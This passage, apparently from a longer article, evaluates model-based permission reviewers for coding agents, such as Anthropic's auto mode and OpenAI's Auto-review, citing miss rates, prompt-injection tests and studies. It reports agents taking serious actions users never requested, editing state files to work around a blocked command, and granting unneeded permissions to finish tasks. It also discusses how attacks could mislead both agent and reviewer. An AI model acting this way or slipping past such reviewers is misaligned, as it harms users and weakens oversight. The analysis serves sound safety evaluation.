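The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 cases, and its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise a force-push. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is a big gain for a user who bypasses all prompts but "arguably a regression" for one who reviews every action carefully.

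If one call in 1,000 were dangerous, these rates would mean about four harmless calls blocked for every 0.83 dangerous ones, so roughly five in six blocks would be false alarms. A person would soon learn to ignore such alarms. An advantage of this design is that the agent handles most of them itself by trying another way.

In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of the actions that went beyond the user's request and 99.3% of the prompt injections in three categories of attack. The injection figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although OpenAI considered most of the additional misses not serious enough to deny. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 internal actions, 720 needed review. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven, and only three of those denials ended in a question to the user.

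That is an approval rate of 99%, higher than the 97% that Anthropic took as a sign that people were clicking reflexively. Approval rates are weak evidence of how carefully either a model or a person reviews actions. Cursor reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats in Auto-review mode are interrupted at least once. Those figures measure convenience, and we can't tell from them how many harmful actions got through.

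Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode in a two-week pilot with Anthropic by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public. On attacks that Apollo had held back, the revised classifier caught about half of those the original version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

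### Harm in flagged sessions

In August, when auto mode became the default, Anthropic also published a comparison based on real use. It covered sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of these sessions in manual mode and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

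Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions only, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in either group. Suppose users ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and ten in each did serious harm. If the safety systems had flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto-mode ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic would need to publish how often it flagged sessions in each mode to rule this out.

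Users also chose their own mode during those months. Auto mode reached the Pro plan only in the week of 18 May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*. Early adopters may have had different projects and habits from people who stayed with prompts. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, so it is less likely to result from the choice of one cutoff, but both problems remain. The experiment with paid testers is better evidence because the people and the classifier judged the same commands.

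### A commissioned test of prompt injection

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether planted instructions could make agents do irreversible harm, such as stealing data or committing fraud. Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, and had kept the scenarios from Anthropic. It tested Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the newest public versions as of 17 July, and gave both the same browser tools through MCP.

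| Agent | Attacks that succeeded with a model reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with no approvals at all |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the Claude models in auto mode, but almost none succeeded without it either. If the 0.09% success rate without auto mode is an average over the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the test could hardly measure what the classifier added. In Codex, by contrast, Auto-review cut successful attacks from about 137 to 42. The two products differed in this test mostly because their underlying models differ, and Anthropic itself describes the results as a measurement of the underlying models.

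The attacks may also have been more effective against one product than the other. Trajectory Labs optimized them against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model that wasn't in the reported results. That could have made them more effective against its successors, but Anthropic may also have trained those models against similar attacks. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures, and Anthropic noted that this could change the result. Ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent tests, and even if every attack in the 72 scenarios failed, attacks could still succeed in about 4% of similar scenarios.

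### Ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent evaluation from April, reports the weakest results for auto mode. The researchers wrote 128 requests for work on software infrastructure. Each made the user's aim clear but left open how much the agent could touch or how much risk it could take. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each action with a reference answer.

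Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). One reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which never reach the classifier. For example, when the usual command for a cleanup was unavailable, agents edited the files that record the system's state instead. Among the 160 actions the classifier did review, it still missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked, and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

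Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose hard cases. They also tested an early version of the classifier, which Anthropic has since changed. Still, people often give agents short, vague requests, so the error rate in ordinary work is probably between the two figures. File edits that skip the classifier may matter less to someone who mainly uses MCP servers, since calls to those servers go to the classifier unless a rule allows them.

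*Ajar* (2026) found that auto mode allowed every test call presented to it when the instruction for the call was in the user's message. This is roughly what Anthropic intends for soft rules, and it makes sense if the user understands what they asked for. But if a user pastes a stranger's ticket into the chat, instructions planted in the ticket could look like the user's own request.

### Can a model know what the user wants?

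In May 2026, Wang, Li and Tian argued in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that people must stay involved in these decisions. They surveyed 21 agent products and found none that used a model to check actions against the user's intent. They took this as evidence that companies had learned from experience to rely on people. The count is now out of date, because three of their examples, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, had introduced a model reviewer by the end of May. Anthropic had begun previewing its reviewer before the survey's April cutoff.

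Their other arguments don't depend on the count. One is that requests leave out information that no model can supply, however capable. For example, only the user knows whether a folder of old invoices matters. The misses Anthropic examined support this, since the classifier usually understood the command but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. But a person who approves without reading doesn't supply the missing information either. Wang and colleagues accept that current prompts work badly, and suggest that the model look for ambiguities and ask about them before the task starts. They cite an experiment in which asking users to clarify improved agents' success by up to 74%.

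They also argue that an attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead the model that guards it. Anthropic's classifier is harder to reach because it doesn't read tool outputs. But it does read the arguments of each call, and a hijacked agent could copy an attacker's words into an email or a script comment. The attack would then have to get past the scan of tool outputs, mislead the agent, and still look harmless to the classifier. This is much harder than fooling one model, provided the three models fail in different ways.

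Wang and colleagues would rather have users state their intent directly, for example with a rule that allows reads only within one folder. Ordinary code can enforce such a rule exactly, while a model can only estimate whether reading a password file is relevant to fixing a bug. Auto mode allows this approach, because deny rules take effect before the classifier and nothing in the conversation can override them. However, it is difficult to get people to write such rules. Most of the standing rules in Yan's experiment were "ask", which only postponed the decision.

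### Agents that approve their own requests

A model may approve a permission request just to get on with its task. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (August 2026), a study of phone agents, tested this without an attacker by inserting Android permission dialogs into 67 ordinary tasks, such as setting an alarm. Each of four models ran every task with four different dialogs, for a total of 1,072 trials. One dialog was for a permission the task needed, and the other three were for permissions it didn't need, such as microphone access for an alarm clock.

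The models granted between 25.6% (GPT-5) and 69.2% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the unneeded permissions. Their answers depended heavily on context. In one case, a calendar app asked for the user's contacts to share playlists. The models approved the request in 6 of 41 trials while playing music, but in 43 of 56 trials while working in the calendar.

Telling the models to check step by step whether the task required the permission reduced unneeded grants to 1.5% or less. But the share of needed permissions that the models granted also fell, from between 67.6% and 100% to between 16.2% and 52.9%.

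In this study the same model did the task and answered the dialog. Auto mode and Auto-review separate the two jobs, and Trębacz and colleagues give the same pressure to finish as a reason to separate them. The phone study therefore supports using a separate reviewer, although its researchers didn't test one. It also counts against letting an agent answer permission requests from other programs, which can happen when it operates a browser or a phone.

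### Reviewers that users can't see

Wang and colleagues point out that people can't judge how far to trust a safeguard they can't see, or work out why it blocked something. An unseen reviewer is a bigger problem if the user has asked for a prompt, as when Claude approved an email draft without announcing it.

Codex is the more open of the two main products. OpenAI publishes the reviewer's code and policy, and Codex keeps transcripts of its reviews. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry, which the reviewer checks again. Anthropic has not released auto mode's source, according to *Ajar*, but a command in Claude Code prints the default rules. The rules show what the classifier should do, but someone has to test it after each update to find out what it does in unusual cases.

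Users may not notice that they have handed approval to a model. In July, Cursor's prompt for a terminal command included a pre-ticked box labelled "Enable Auto-review". Clicking "Run" approved the command and permanently changed the setting, according to a reply in *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a thread by a user who thought the setting kept resetting itself. Paul_Boudreaux complained in *Run mode not respected* that this violated users' consent. The reply called the box an intentional nudge. Most Firefox users left a similar box ticked in 2013, so many Cursor users have probably switched to a model reviewer while approving a command.
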